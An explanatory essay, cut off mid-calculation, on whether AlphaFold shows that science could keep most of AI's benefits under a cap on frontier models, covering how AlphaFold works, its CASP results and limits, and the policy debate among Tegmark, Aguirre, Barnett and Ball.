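# Protein structure prediction as a test of whether scientific gains from AI need frontier scaling

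## Protein structure, training compute and the argument drawn from AlphaFold

AlphaFold is an artificial intelligence system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its chemical building blocks. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, entered the first version in a scientific contest in 2018 and a far more accurate second version, AlphaFold 2, in 2020. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold has become a standard example in arguments about AI policy. DeepMind trained it with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, and it only predicts molecular structures. Some people infer that governments could restrict the largest AI models and still keep most of AI's benefits to science. That inference depends on several claims, some about biology and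 some about how people build AI.

### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Almost all living things build their proteins from the same 20 kinds, and their DNA encodes the order. Three DNA letters stand for one amino acid; ATG, for example, stands for methionine. The amino acids attract and repel one another, and the chain folds into a particular shape. The protein's structure is this shape, described as the arrangement of all its atoms in space.

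A protein's shape matters because proteins do much of their work by fitting against other molecules. In 1989, structural biologists first reported the structure of HIV-1 protease, an enzyme that the AIDS virus needs to replicate. The enzyme had a well-defined pocket, and chemists designed molecules to fit the pocket and block the enzyme. One of these, saquinavir, became the first drug of its type approved in the United States, in 1995. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, an economic study of AlphaFold's effects, use this case to explain why drug developers want structures. They warn that its speed was unusual because regulators hurried in response to the epidemic, and that the usual path takes 10 to 15 years. Their other examples are Cas9, a protein whose structure helped researchers refine CRISPR gene editing, and the spike protein of the Covid-19 virus,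 whose structure let vaccine designers build a stabilised copy for the mRNA vaccines.

Finding a single protein structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, send X-rays through it and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the protein in a thin layer of ice, image them with an electron beam and combine the images. Cryo-electron microscopy equipment costs millions of dollars.

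Researchers deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that dates from the early 1970s. Since the 1990s, journals have required researchers to deposit any structure they publish there. The archive now has about 250,000 entries. Many show a protein that somebody had already solved, and Hill and Stein put the number of unique protein structures at around 130,000. DeepMind used this archive to train AlphaFold.

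The order of amino acids, by contrast, is easy to determine, because a laboratory can read it off the DNA. Public databases hold the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, but fewer than 0.1% of those have an experimentally determined structure. The prediction problem, which biologists have worked on for more than half a century, is to compute a protein's shape from its sequence alone. Trying every possible shape would take too long. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. If it tried 10^13 of them every second, it would need 10^34 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Yet real proteins fold, often in less than a second, so there must be regularities that a good enough method could exploit.

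Computational biologists set up the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994 to find out which prediction methods worked. Every two years, the organisers collect protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released, and give the competing teams only the sequences. Assessors then compare each prediction with the experimental structure. Teams cannot tune their methods to unpublished answers, so CASP is a stricter test than most tests AI developers use. This is why biologists believed the result in 2020, when AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy.

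### What "narrow" and "cheap" mean

AlphaFold and the models behind chatbots are both neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. To train one, developers feed it examples, score its output, nudge the numbers in the direction that improves the score, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a computer.)

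Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, puts the compute used to train models like the GPT series, Claude and Gemini at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Doing that many calculations by hand would take everyone on Earth around a billion years, at one calculation per person every five seconds. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, also available on the essay's website, he puts AlphaFold's training compute at a hundred-thousandth of that for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The ratio is rough, but his argument would hold even if it were off by a wide margin.

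A narrow model does one kind of task in one domain, and its makers would have to retrain it for anything else. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. Most current ones are based on large language models (LLMs), which are networks that learn to predict text. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable and most expensive to train at its time, so which models count as frontier changes as newer ones arrive. A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several companies openly aim to build, would match or beat top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would exceed that level.

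Whether a model is narrow is a separate question from how much compute it took to train. AlphaFold is narrow and took little compute, but a small language model that runs on a phone also takes little compute and is general. A company could also train a model that handles only proteins with as much compute as a chatbot. The distinction matters when drafting rules. A cap based only on compute would leave the phone model alone and may restrict the large protein model, while a rule that exempts narrow models would allow the protein model at any size. Some models would be harder to classify. Aguirre expects that under a fixed budget developers might spend half on general training and half on making the model excellent at a few tasks, and it is not obvious whether an exemption for narrow models would cover such a model.

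### The argument in six premises

People who cite AlphaFold in favour of limits rarely spell out every step. Written in full, the argument has six premises:

1. AlphaFold is narrow, and training it took little compute.
2. It brought a major scientific benefit.
3. It did not depend on frontier general-purpose AI.
4. Science can get other large gains in the same way.
5. General-purpose models add little that narrow ones cannot.
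6. Lawmakers can write a cap that stops frontier models and spares work like AlphaFold.

Two conclusions depend on these premises. The weak conclusion is that some major scientific benefits of AI would survive a cap on frontier models. Premises 1, 2, 3 and 6 are enough to establish it, because it requires only that such benefits exist, and one good example proves that. It holds even if chemistry and climate science never get an equivalent of AlphaFold.

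On one reading, the weak conclusion is already true but not very interesting. DeepMind has put predictions for more than 200 million proteins into a free public database, and a cap on future training would not remove them. The reading worth debating is that people working under a cap could still have produced AlphaFold, or could produce the next system like it. That claim depends mostly on premise 3. If AlphaFold's makers relied on methods, chips or colleagues that existed only because companies were racing to build general models, a cap might leave a narrow model legal but still remove what people need to build it.

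The strong conclusion is that science would lose little from a cap on frontier models. Let *T* be everything science would gain from AI without a cap, and *N* what it would gain from the models that a cap allows. Science would therefore lose *T* − *N* under the cap. AlphaFold is evidence that *N* is large, but it provides no evidence about *T*, which could be many times larger.

The argument needs both premises 4 and 5 to close this gap. Premise 5 is that narrow models could in principle supply almost everything in *T*. Premise 4 is that they can do so in practice, because other fields also have a well-posed question, good data and a method that doesn't need a giant budget. If only premise 5 fails, science under a cap gets a dozen systems like AlphaFold but still forgoes something bigger, whereas if only premise 4 fails, the narrow substitutes would not be available in practice.

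Premise 5 is also stronger than a supporter of caps needs it to be. A cap set at the level of existing models would leave those models in use, including general-purpose ones, and science would lose only what larger models would have added. This position is easier to defend, but it depends on how useful today's general-purpose models are and how much better the next ones would be, and AlphaFold provides no evidence about either.

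### Tools or general agents

The most prominent defender of the strong conclusion is Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) defines "tool AI" as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He notes that tool AI had just won a Nobel Prize, referring to AlphaFold, and argues that AGI "does not add much value at the present time" beyond what tools will deliver. This is very nearly premise 5, but the essay offers little support for it. Its examples, such as fewer road deaths, better energy technology and customised education, are benefits that tools might bring, and Tegmark credits even AlphaFold only with the potential to revolutionise medicine.

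Tegmark has kept to this position. In Lisbon in November 2024, he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). In a talk there a year later, summarized in Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, he sorted AI systems by three powers: intelligence in a domain, generality and autonomy. He said that AlphaFold and self-driving cars have only one or two of these and stay controllable, and that the danger comes from systems with all three. In July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he asked for safety standards like those for medicines, so that companies would compete to cure cancer instead of racing to replace people.

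Anthony Aguirre, also a physicist and a co-founder of the same institute, supports premise 4 with a general claim that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. The condition "discrete, well-defined" matters because some scientific tasks, such as deciding which experiment to run next, don't meet it. Predicting a protein's structure meets it about as well as any problem in science, since there is a right answer and an archive full of examples. Aguirre himself mentions that driving looked like a narrow task, but a car that drives itself safely enough seems to need extensive knowledge of the world.

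Keep The Future Human states the strong conclusion most plainly, saying that with a cap "we may lose surprisingly little". Aguirre's reasons go well beyond AlphaFold. He thinks people have barely begun to use the general-purpose models they already have. He expects caps to push companies' money into smaller and more specialised systems. He also thinks medicine needs better tools for its existing biologists and chemists more than it needs artificial ones. His "tool AI" is a wider category than narrow AI, because it includes human-level general systems as long as people keep control of them. He is therefore defending the easier version of premise 5. He concedes that cures for diseases will take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he would accept it to avoid the risk of losing control of AI.

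A simpler version of the case circulates on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay there, rates a specialised system like AlphaFold as worth much more to humanity than LLMs. The same idea came up in response to Matthew Barnett, who wants faster AI development and argued in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) that delay leads to deaths. A commenter, Guy Raveh, suggested speeding up the useful tools and slowing down LLMs, because most scientific advances from AI so far seemed to come from biological applications like AlphaFold. That was already changing when he wrote. Tegmark, a critic of general AI, said in his July interview that AI was by then proving new mathematical theorems.

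Barnett rejected the suggestion. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose agents, AI systems that can replace human workers in many kinds of jobs, because medical progress needs far more than discoveries. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries developing first, including large-scale helium liquefaction. He likewise predicts that better medical AI alone will not cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease.

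This objection to premise 5 has some force, since a structure predictor speeds up one step in a long chain. But it is a forecast, and Barnett offers no measurements to support it. The chain he describes would also slow his agents down. Software that can do every kind of office work still has to wait for people to build the helium plant and for clinical trials to produce results.

DeepMind's own choices appear to fit Barnett's view better than Tegmark's. Hassabis, who runs the company, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he wants to build "the ultimate tool for science", and in 2026 DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team and moved most of its members to Gemini, its general-purpose model. But the move is weak evidence about which kind of AI will advance science. Randolph reported in August, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that AlphaFold had largely done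 the job DeepMind built it for and that outside researchers were already continuing the work. Companies also assign staff according to where they expect revenue.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, disputes premise 6. He debated Tegmark in late 2025 on a podcast episode that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast as *Superintelligence*. Ball said that any law against superintelligence has to define it, and that a plausible definition would also ban systems people would want. He described one that has largely solved mathematics and compresses a century of progress in some sciences into a decade, and guessed that it would exist by about 2030 without the dangers Tegmark fears. Tegmark answered that the law needs no definition, because it can require companies to show that a product is safe, as drug makers must. That may deal with the drafting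 problem, but it is a licensing system, not a cap. Aguirre does propose a cap, which is at least easy to write into a statute as a number of FLOP, but it would still stop Ball's imagined system if building it took more compute than the cap allows.

Barnett goes further than Ball and denies that good drafting could help. He thinks general agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so no rule can remove the risk without removing the usefulness. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample because it is useful and fairly harmless, but he can reply that its benefits are small compared with those he expects from agents. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how large the benefits and risks are. Barnett would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a decade's delay for one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion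 people would die in that time whom faster medicine might have saved. That estimate looks high, since about 60 million people a year die of all causes, or some 600 million in a decade. It also assumes that a cap on frontier models would delay nearly all of the relevant medical progress, when it would delay very little of it if the strong conclusion is right.

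## How AlphaFold works and in what sense it is narrow

AlphaFold 2, the version that won the 2020 contest, takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and outputs a 3D position for every atom except the hydrogens. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Some earlier researchers had tried to simulate the physical forces between atoms, but this takes too much computation for even a medium-sized protein, and nobody had accurate enough models of the forces. Others compared related proteins and looked for evidence of their shape in how they had evolved. AlphaFold relies mainly on this evolutionary evidence, and its developers also built some geometry into the network.

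### Clues from related proteins

AlphaFold first uses standard programs to search sequence databases for relatives of the protein, such as its counterparts in mice, yeast or soil bacteria. The programs line up the sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, where each column holds the same position in every relative. One of the databases, custom-made for AlphaFold, groups 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families. If the Protein Data Bank holds structures of close relatives, AlphaFold can use a few of them as templates, but it often does well without any.

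An alignment contains clues about shape because evolution tends to preserve contacts. Suppose two amino acids are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that reverses one of the charges makes them repel each other, which may ruin the protein. A further mutation that reverses the other charge restores the attraction. In most surviving relatives, therefore, either both have changed or neither has. Here is an invented family, in which K stands for lysine (positive) and E for glutamate (negative):

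| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative A | G | K | V | L | E | S |
| Relative B | G | K | V | L | E | T |
| Relative C | G | K | I | L | E | S |
| Relative D | G | E | V | L | K | S |
| Relative E | G | E | V | L | K | T |
| Relative F | G | E | I | L | K | S |

Positions 2 and 5 always change together. A standard measure of this is mutual information:

*MI* = Σ *p*(*a*,*b*) × log₂ [ *p*(*a*,*b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*)) ]

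Here *p*(*a*,*b*) is the share of relatives that have amino acid *a* in one column and *b* in the other, and the sum runs over all combinations that occur. For positions 2 and 5, the combinations K–E and E–K each make up half of the family, so the result is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. For positions 2 and 3 it is zero, because V is twice as common as I whichever letter position 2 holds. Position 4 never varies, so it provides no information about its contacts. With only six relatives, some columns match by chance, which is why positions 3 and 6 score 0.25 bits although nothing links them.

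Indirect links between positions can also create false signals. If position 10 touches position 40, and 40 touches 90, then 10 and 90 may change together without touching. Contact predictions were poor for many years, partly because methods that looked at one pair at a time couldn't separate direct from indirect links. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that researchers got better results from about 2010 by fitting all the pairs at once. In 2017, neural networks extracted good contact maps even from small families.

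AlphaFold 2 learns which positions in the alignment depend on each other, rather than computing a fixed statistic such as mutual information. During training, its developers hid random letters of the alignment and had the network fill them in, just as some language models are trained to fill in missing words. The network can only do this well if it learns those dependencies.

Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. They also tested the effect of removing two databases that are rich in sequences from environmental samples. Removing just one lowered the average score on the contest proteins by less than a point out of 100, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, and a few proteins lost more than 20. Their explanation is that the network needs the alignment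 to find roughly the right shape, and can then refine that shape mostly without it.

### From the alignment to a structure

The largest part of the network, the Evoformer, works on two tables of numbers. One represents the alignment. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein and encodes how the two are likely to sit relative to each other. A protein with 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries. The Evoformer consists of 48 successive blocks. In each block, alignment columns that vary together change the pair representation, and the pair representation changes which parts of the alignment the network weighs most heavily. This weighting is called attention, and AI researchers first developed it for processing language.

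The entries of the pair table have to be consistent with one another, or no three-dimensional object could match them. If one amino acid is 5 ångströms from another, which is 6 ångströms from a third, the two at the ends can be at most 11 ångströms apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) The developers therefore made the network update the table in triangles. Writing *z*(*i*,*j*) for the entry on positions *i* and *j*, and leaving out some scaling, one of these updates is:

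*z*(*i*,*j*) ← *z*(*i*,*j*) + Σₖ *a*(*z*(*i*,*k*)) × *b*(*z*(*j*,*k*))

The functions *a* and *b* are learned. The entry for *i* and *j* receives information from the other two sides of every triangle that contains them. The formula makes rules like the one about distances easy to learn, but does not contain them. Another kind of triangle update uses attention. Networks with only one kind still produced accurate structures, but the combination worked better.

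The structure module then turns the pair table into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each amino acid as a small rigid triangle that can move and turn freely, and it starts with all the triangles at the same point. In each round it computes a shift and a rotation for every triangle. Neighbouring triangles don't have to join up, so the network can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. Small additional networks predict the angles of the side chains, the parts in which the 20 amino acids differ. At the end, a conventional physics program repairs the remaining breaks and clashes, but this doesn't make the structure more accurate.

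AlphaFold feeds its output back into the network and runs it again, a process called recycling. To see how a structure develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the network's 48 blocks and recorded its output over four passes, giving 192 intermediate structures. For a bacterial transport protein called LmrP, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the Covid-19 virus, the network rearranged the pieces through nearly all its blocks before settling on a structure.

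### How the network learned

Training needs a score, or loss, for how wrong a prediction is. AlphaFold 2's main loss compares the predicted and the true structure from the standpoint of each amino acid in turn. It lays one structure over the other so that amino acid *k* matches exactly in position and orientation, and then measures how far every atom *i* is from its true place:

loss = average over all *k* and *i* of min( |predicted position − true position|, *c* )

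The cap *c* stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the loss. This loss also penalizes a mirror image of the correct protein, which a comparison of distances would miss. A protein and its mirror image have the same distances between atoms, just as a left hand and a right hand have the same distances between fingertips. Several smaller losses train the network to fill in the hidden letters, predict distances between positions and estimate its own accuracy.

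The developers also used AlphaFold's own predictions as training data. They first trained a network on experimental structures and had it predict structures for about 356,000 other sequences. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of the examples from the confident predictions and one quarter from the Protein Data Bank. The new network could do more than copy the old one's answers and mistakes because its task was harder. The old network had used full alignments, while the new one had to reach the same answers from thinned-out alignments and cropped proteins. This procedure, called self-distillation, improved accuracy considerably.

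### How to read the confidence scores

Along with each structure, AlphaFold outputs estimates of its own error. The score that users see first is pLDDT, short for predicted local distance difference test. It rates each amino acid from 0 to 100, estimating how well the predicted distances between it and nearby atoms will agree with experiment. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) colours structures blue above 90, cyan from 70 to 90, yellow from 50 to 70 and orange below 50. Users can generally rely on the details of the blue parts and the path of the backbone in the cyan parts, but they should not interpret the shape of the orange parts.

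Jumper and colleagues checked the pLDDT score on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. On average it was almost exactly right, with a pLDDT of 80 corresponding to a true value of about 79. Individual proteins varied around that average, and the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.76. Independent programs have struggled to do better. At CASP16 in 2024, entrants had to pick the most accurate structures from sets of about 8,000 candidates per protein. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' overview of that round, reports that choosing by AlphaFold 2's own scores came closest to the best available choice.

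A predicted structure can have a high pLDDT everywhere and still be wrong as a whole. Many proteins have two or more compact parts, called domains, joined by flexible links, and AlphaFold may predict each domain correctly but place them wrongly relative to each other. The predicted aligned error (PAE) helps a biologist check for this. For each pair of positions, it estimates how many ångströms off one would be if the predicted and true structures were lined up at the other. Software draws these estimates as a square map. If the map shows low error within each domain and high error between them, a biologist can trust the domains but not their arrangement. The same applies to complexes of several proteins. In one example from Abramson and colleagues, the predicted error was low for two pairs of chains whose contacts AlphaFold had predicted well, and highest for two pairs whose contacts it had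 got wrong.

### The CASP results

CASP's main measure is the global distance test, or GDT_TS. The assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and count what percentage of the amino acids, each represented by one central carbon atom, lies within each of four distances of the right place: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. The score is the average of the four percentages. If 40% are within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 75. According to a rough guide by Lupas and colleagues, who belonged to the assessment team in 2020, a score around 20 is close to random, and a score around 50 means the overall fold is right. Above 80, most details are right, and above 95, a prediction is as good as a model built from experimental data.

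DeepMind's first AlphaFold, which entered CASP13 in 2018, used a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids. A separate procedure then searched for a chain shape that fitted those distances. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold won clearly on proteins without known relatives, scoring 52.8 against the next group's 36.6. These scores add up how far each entry stood above the average, in standard deviations. But AlphaFold produced the best model for only about a third of the proteins, and Lupas and colleagues regard it as an incremental advance.

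AlphaFold 2 was a complete redesign. At CASP14 in 2020, its median score was 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the best of the other entries scored below 60. Its typical error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

The result was so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said the unknown group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could test this with a membrane protein whose structure was still unknown, so nobody could have looked up the answer. They had failed for almost a decade to work out the structure from their X-ray data, because the calculation needs a good approximate model to start from. They used AlphaFold's prediction as the starting model and solved the structure readily.

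AlphaFold was also accurate on proteins outside the contest. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that these are on average easier than CASP's. Jumper and colleagues tested 3,144 recently published chains without a close relative in the training data and found a median backbone error of 1.46 ångströms. The error is higher than the contest figure partly because they scored whole chains, in which a misplaced domain counts as an error, while CASP scored domains separately.

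Predictions for single proteins have had little room to improve since. Scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most predictions now match experiments as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. The best groups mostly run AlphaFold with better alignments or more attempts. A Chinese team won the single-protein category at CASP17 in 2026 with software that runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best result, according to a Xinhua report by 毛 and 杨 (2026), *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*.

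### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 2 can only handle chains of amino acids, because its rigid triangles and side-chain angles have no equivalent in a drug molecule or a metal ion. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, is a co-folding model, meaning that it predicts the joint structure of a protein and whatever is bound to it. Users enter the sequences of proteins, DNA or RNA, and describe small molecules (ligands) in a standard notation that lists their atoms and bonds.

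For AlphaFold 3, the developers changed both halves of the network. The new version processes the alignment in only four blocks, then works with the pair table and a summary of the input sequence. The Pairformer, which replaces the Evoformer, has 48 blocks and keeps the triangle updates.

A diffusion module replaces the structure module and works directly on atoms. To train it, the developers took known structures, added random noise to the atoms' positions and had the network recover the originals. The network has to learn local chemistry, such as bond lengths, to remove a little noise, and how the large pieces fit together to remove a lot. To make a prediction, the module starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step, much as AI image generators do. Each random start gives a somewhat different structure, so users normally generate 25 and keep the one with the highest confidence.

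Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 did substantially better than methods that specialise in one type of molecule in all but one category. One test used 428 proteins with a bound ligand and counted a prediction as successful if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its true position. AlphaFold 3 clearly beat Vina, a standard program for this task, even though Vina used the protein's experimental structure and AlphaFold 3 did not. On RNA, AlphaFold 3 did worse than the best entry that had help from human experts.

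Diffusion also has disadvantages. The network produces sharp local detail even when it is uncertain, so it can produce a plausible structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed structure. The developers reduced this problem by adding training data predicted by an earlier AlphaFold version, which represents such stretches as long, loose loops. AlphaFold 3 also gets the handedness of molecules wrong in 4.4% of cases on the ligand test and sometimes places atoms on top of one another.

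### What AlphaFold does not predict well

Both versions were trained on the Protein Data Bank, where most entries show a protein in one fixed shape, but many proteins change shape as they work. Cereblon, a human protein that some cancer drugs act on, is open when unbound and closes when a drug binds to it. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape with or without the drug. Running it many times with different random seeds also doesn't produce the range of shapes that a protein takes in solution.

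The rest of the field has not solved the problem of predicting proteins with several distinct shapes either. CASP16 included ten such targets, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. Predictors modelled a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one of them. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* compares AlphaFold 2's CASP14 predictions with structures that experimenters determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, a method that measures molecules in solution. The predictions fitted the data at least as well as the experimenters' structures for two proteins, but less well for a third that is very mobile.

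Disordered proteins have no fixed shape, either throughout or over long stretches, and some need this flexibility to function. No single structure could be right for them. AlphaFold usually marks such regions with very low confidence, which is useful, but it can't show which shapes they pass through or how often. CASP16 tested whether methods could predict this range of shapes for two domains joined by a flexible link of only six amino acids. None of the 35 submissions, from AlphaFold or any other method, came close to matching both kinds of measurement they were compared with.

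The effects of single mutations are hard for AlphaFold to predict because changing one amino acid out of 300 barely changes the alignment it uses as input, so the predicted structure tends to stay the same. Many harmful mutations also act by making a protein less stable, and AlphaFold has no output for stability. In 2022, however, several CASP groups correctly predicted that one mutation would make parts of a protein swap places.

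Other weak points come from a lack of evolutionary evidence or known structures. An antibody and the virus protein it attaches to have not evolved together, so there are no paired mutations to show where they touch. At CASP16, even the most successful group on targets of this kind scored poorly on three of the eight. For RNA, neural networks did no better than traditional methods, most likely because the archive holds far fewer structures of RNA than of proteins. Large proteins are also harder to predict. Of the 21 single-protein targets on which even the best prediction scored below 90, 18 came from proteins with at least 500 amino acids.

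How strongly a molecule binds is a separate problem from where it binds. At CASP16, the best predicted ranking of compounds by binding strength had a correlation of 0.42 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect. Giving the teams the experimental structures didn't improve their predictions, so better structure prediction alone would probably not solve this problem. AlphaFold also predicts only a protein's final shape, not how the protein folds into it.

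John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. Randolph, who spoke to him in 2026, restricts that verdict to a specific benchmark. Moult told her that "there's a whole string of these problems" that "certainly aren't fully solved yet", such as how proteins switch between shapes and how other molecules bind to them. The CASP16 results support both statements. How much biologists can do with static structures alone matters for premise 2, that AlphaFold brought a major benefit.

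### What the developers built in and what the network learned

Although AlphaFold 2 is narrow, it learned most of its biochemistry in training rather than from rules that experts wrote down. Its designers did build in a good deal of expert knowledge. They gave it alignments and templates, arranged its updates in triangles, represented the backbone as rigid pieces and designed a loss that is sensitive to handedness. But hydrogen bonds hold much of a protein together, and AlphaFold 2 places them correctly although no part of its loss scores them. It also predicts the right shape for some proteins that only fold around a haem group, the iron-containing molecule that gives blood its colour, even though the haem is not part of the input.

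The network also appears to have learned more than how to read alignments. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* reports that AlphaFold, given no evolutionary information, ranked other programs' structures for the CASP14 proteins significantly better than all the ranking methods in the contest. This suggests that it has learned what well-folded proteins look like in general, and needs the alignment mainly to find a good candidate among the many possible shapes.

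AlphaFold 3 has much less geometry built in than AlphaFold 2. It no longer uses rigid pieces or a special treatment of rotations, yet it is more accurate. AlphaFold is therefore narrow because of its inputs, outputs and training data, not because of expert rules.

### How narrow AlphaFold is

AlphaFold 2 takes one type of input, an amino-acid sequence together with the related sequences and structures that a search finds, and produces one type of output, a structure with error estimates. It can't use language, so nobody can give it an instruction or ask it a question. Its developers minimised a loss during training, but the finished network doesn't pursue goals. It only turns an input into an output, keeps no memory from one protein to the next, and takes no actions. It has one of Tegmark's three powers, intelligence in a domain, but lacks generality and autonomy.

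Defining a narrow model as one that does a single kind of task is still too loose. Soon after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, outside researchers found that they could predict how two proteins fit together just by changing the input, without retraining the network. It could also rank structures predicted by other programs, another task the developers had not trained it for. AlphaFold 3 handles nearly every type of molecule in the archive, and a chemist who works only on ligands could reasonably call it general. It also beat most of the specialized programs, so the broader model was better within this domain. It is easier to defend calling AlphaFold narrow because of its domain than because of the number of tasks it does, since every use produces a molecular structure or an estimate of a structure's accuracy.

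Protein language models are harder to classify as narrow. Their developers train them to fill in or continue protein sequences, as a chatbot's developers do with text, and then reuse what the models have learned for other tasks. ESMFold2, from the Biohub research institute in California, builds on such a model, which was trained on billions of proteins. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that Biohub's researchers used it to predict 1.1 billion structures and to design antibodies and other proteins, many of which worked in the laboratory. It is general in the number of tasks it can do, but it can't write an email or plan a cyberattack. People who want to spare science from a compute cap would presumably prefer an exemption for models confined to biology, which would include ESMFold2, to one for single-task models, which might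 exclude it.

The boundary is also blurred because general-purpose models have begun to learn from protein data, and at least one now contains, in effect, a good protein language model. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginning of little-studied bacterial proteins and tested how well they predicted the next amino acid. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein language model he ran. It lost this advantage when he shuffled the sequences, but kept it on proteins that first became public after its training data ended.

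That has not made it a good structure predictor. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 frontier AI agents on CASP16 proteins and barred them from using other neural networks. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with an average GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without. On the scale from Lupas and colleagues, the first score means roughly the right fold and the second is little better than random. Where a search found no similar known structure, the agents scored less than half of what AlphaFold 3 did. General models may soon close this gap, but in December 2026 the specialised model was still far ahead.

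An agent can also run the specialised models itself. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, and laboratory tests confirmed binders for 14 of them. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, notes that Claude used a range of existing protein models and had about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions from Anthropic. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes the high success rate mainly to ESMFold2, which scored the candidates. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of the binding proteins itself, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 bound to their targets.

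A protein model is still narrow when an agent runs it, because its weights, inputs and outputs stay the same. The combined system, however, can take instructions in plain language, make plans and carry them out. "Narrow" therefore describes a model, and a scientific result may come from a system that contains both narrow and general models. A cap on frontier models would leave ESMFold2 available, and human experts could run it themselves, as they already do. They would lose whatever a more capable agent would have added. We can't tell how much that is from Anthropic's result, because Claude followed a detailed human plan and used the experts' own tools.

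## How much compute protein models use and what more of it buys

Jumper and colleagues report what hardware they used to train AlphaFold 2 and how long training took, which is enough to estimate its training compute and check premise 1, that AlphaFold took little compute to train. Biologists have since trained much larger models. The strong conclusion depends partly on whether the extra compute made those models better. If protein models stop improving well below a compute cap, the cap would do little harm to this part of biology.

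### AlphaFold 2's training compute

DeepMind trained the network on 128 cores of the TPU v3, a Google chip made for neural networks. The first stage took about a week, and a second stage on longer stretches of protein took about four more days. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists a peak speed of 123 trillion operations a second per chip. Each chip has two cores, so one core can do 61.5 trillion. Real training runs fall short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods guide from a nonprofit institute that tracks the growth of AI, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50%. Eleven days are 950,400 seconds, so at 40% utilisation:

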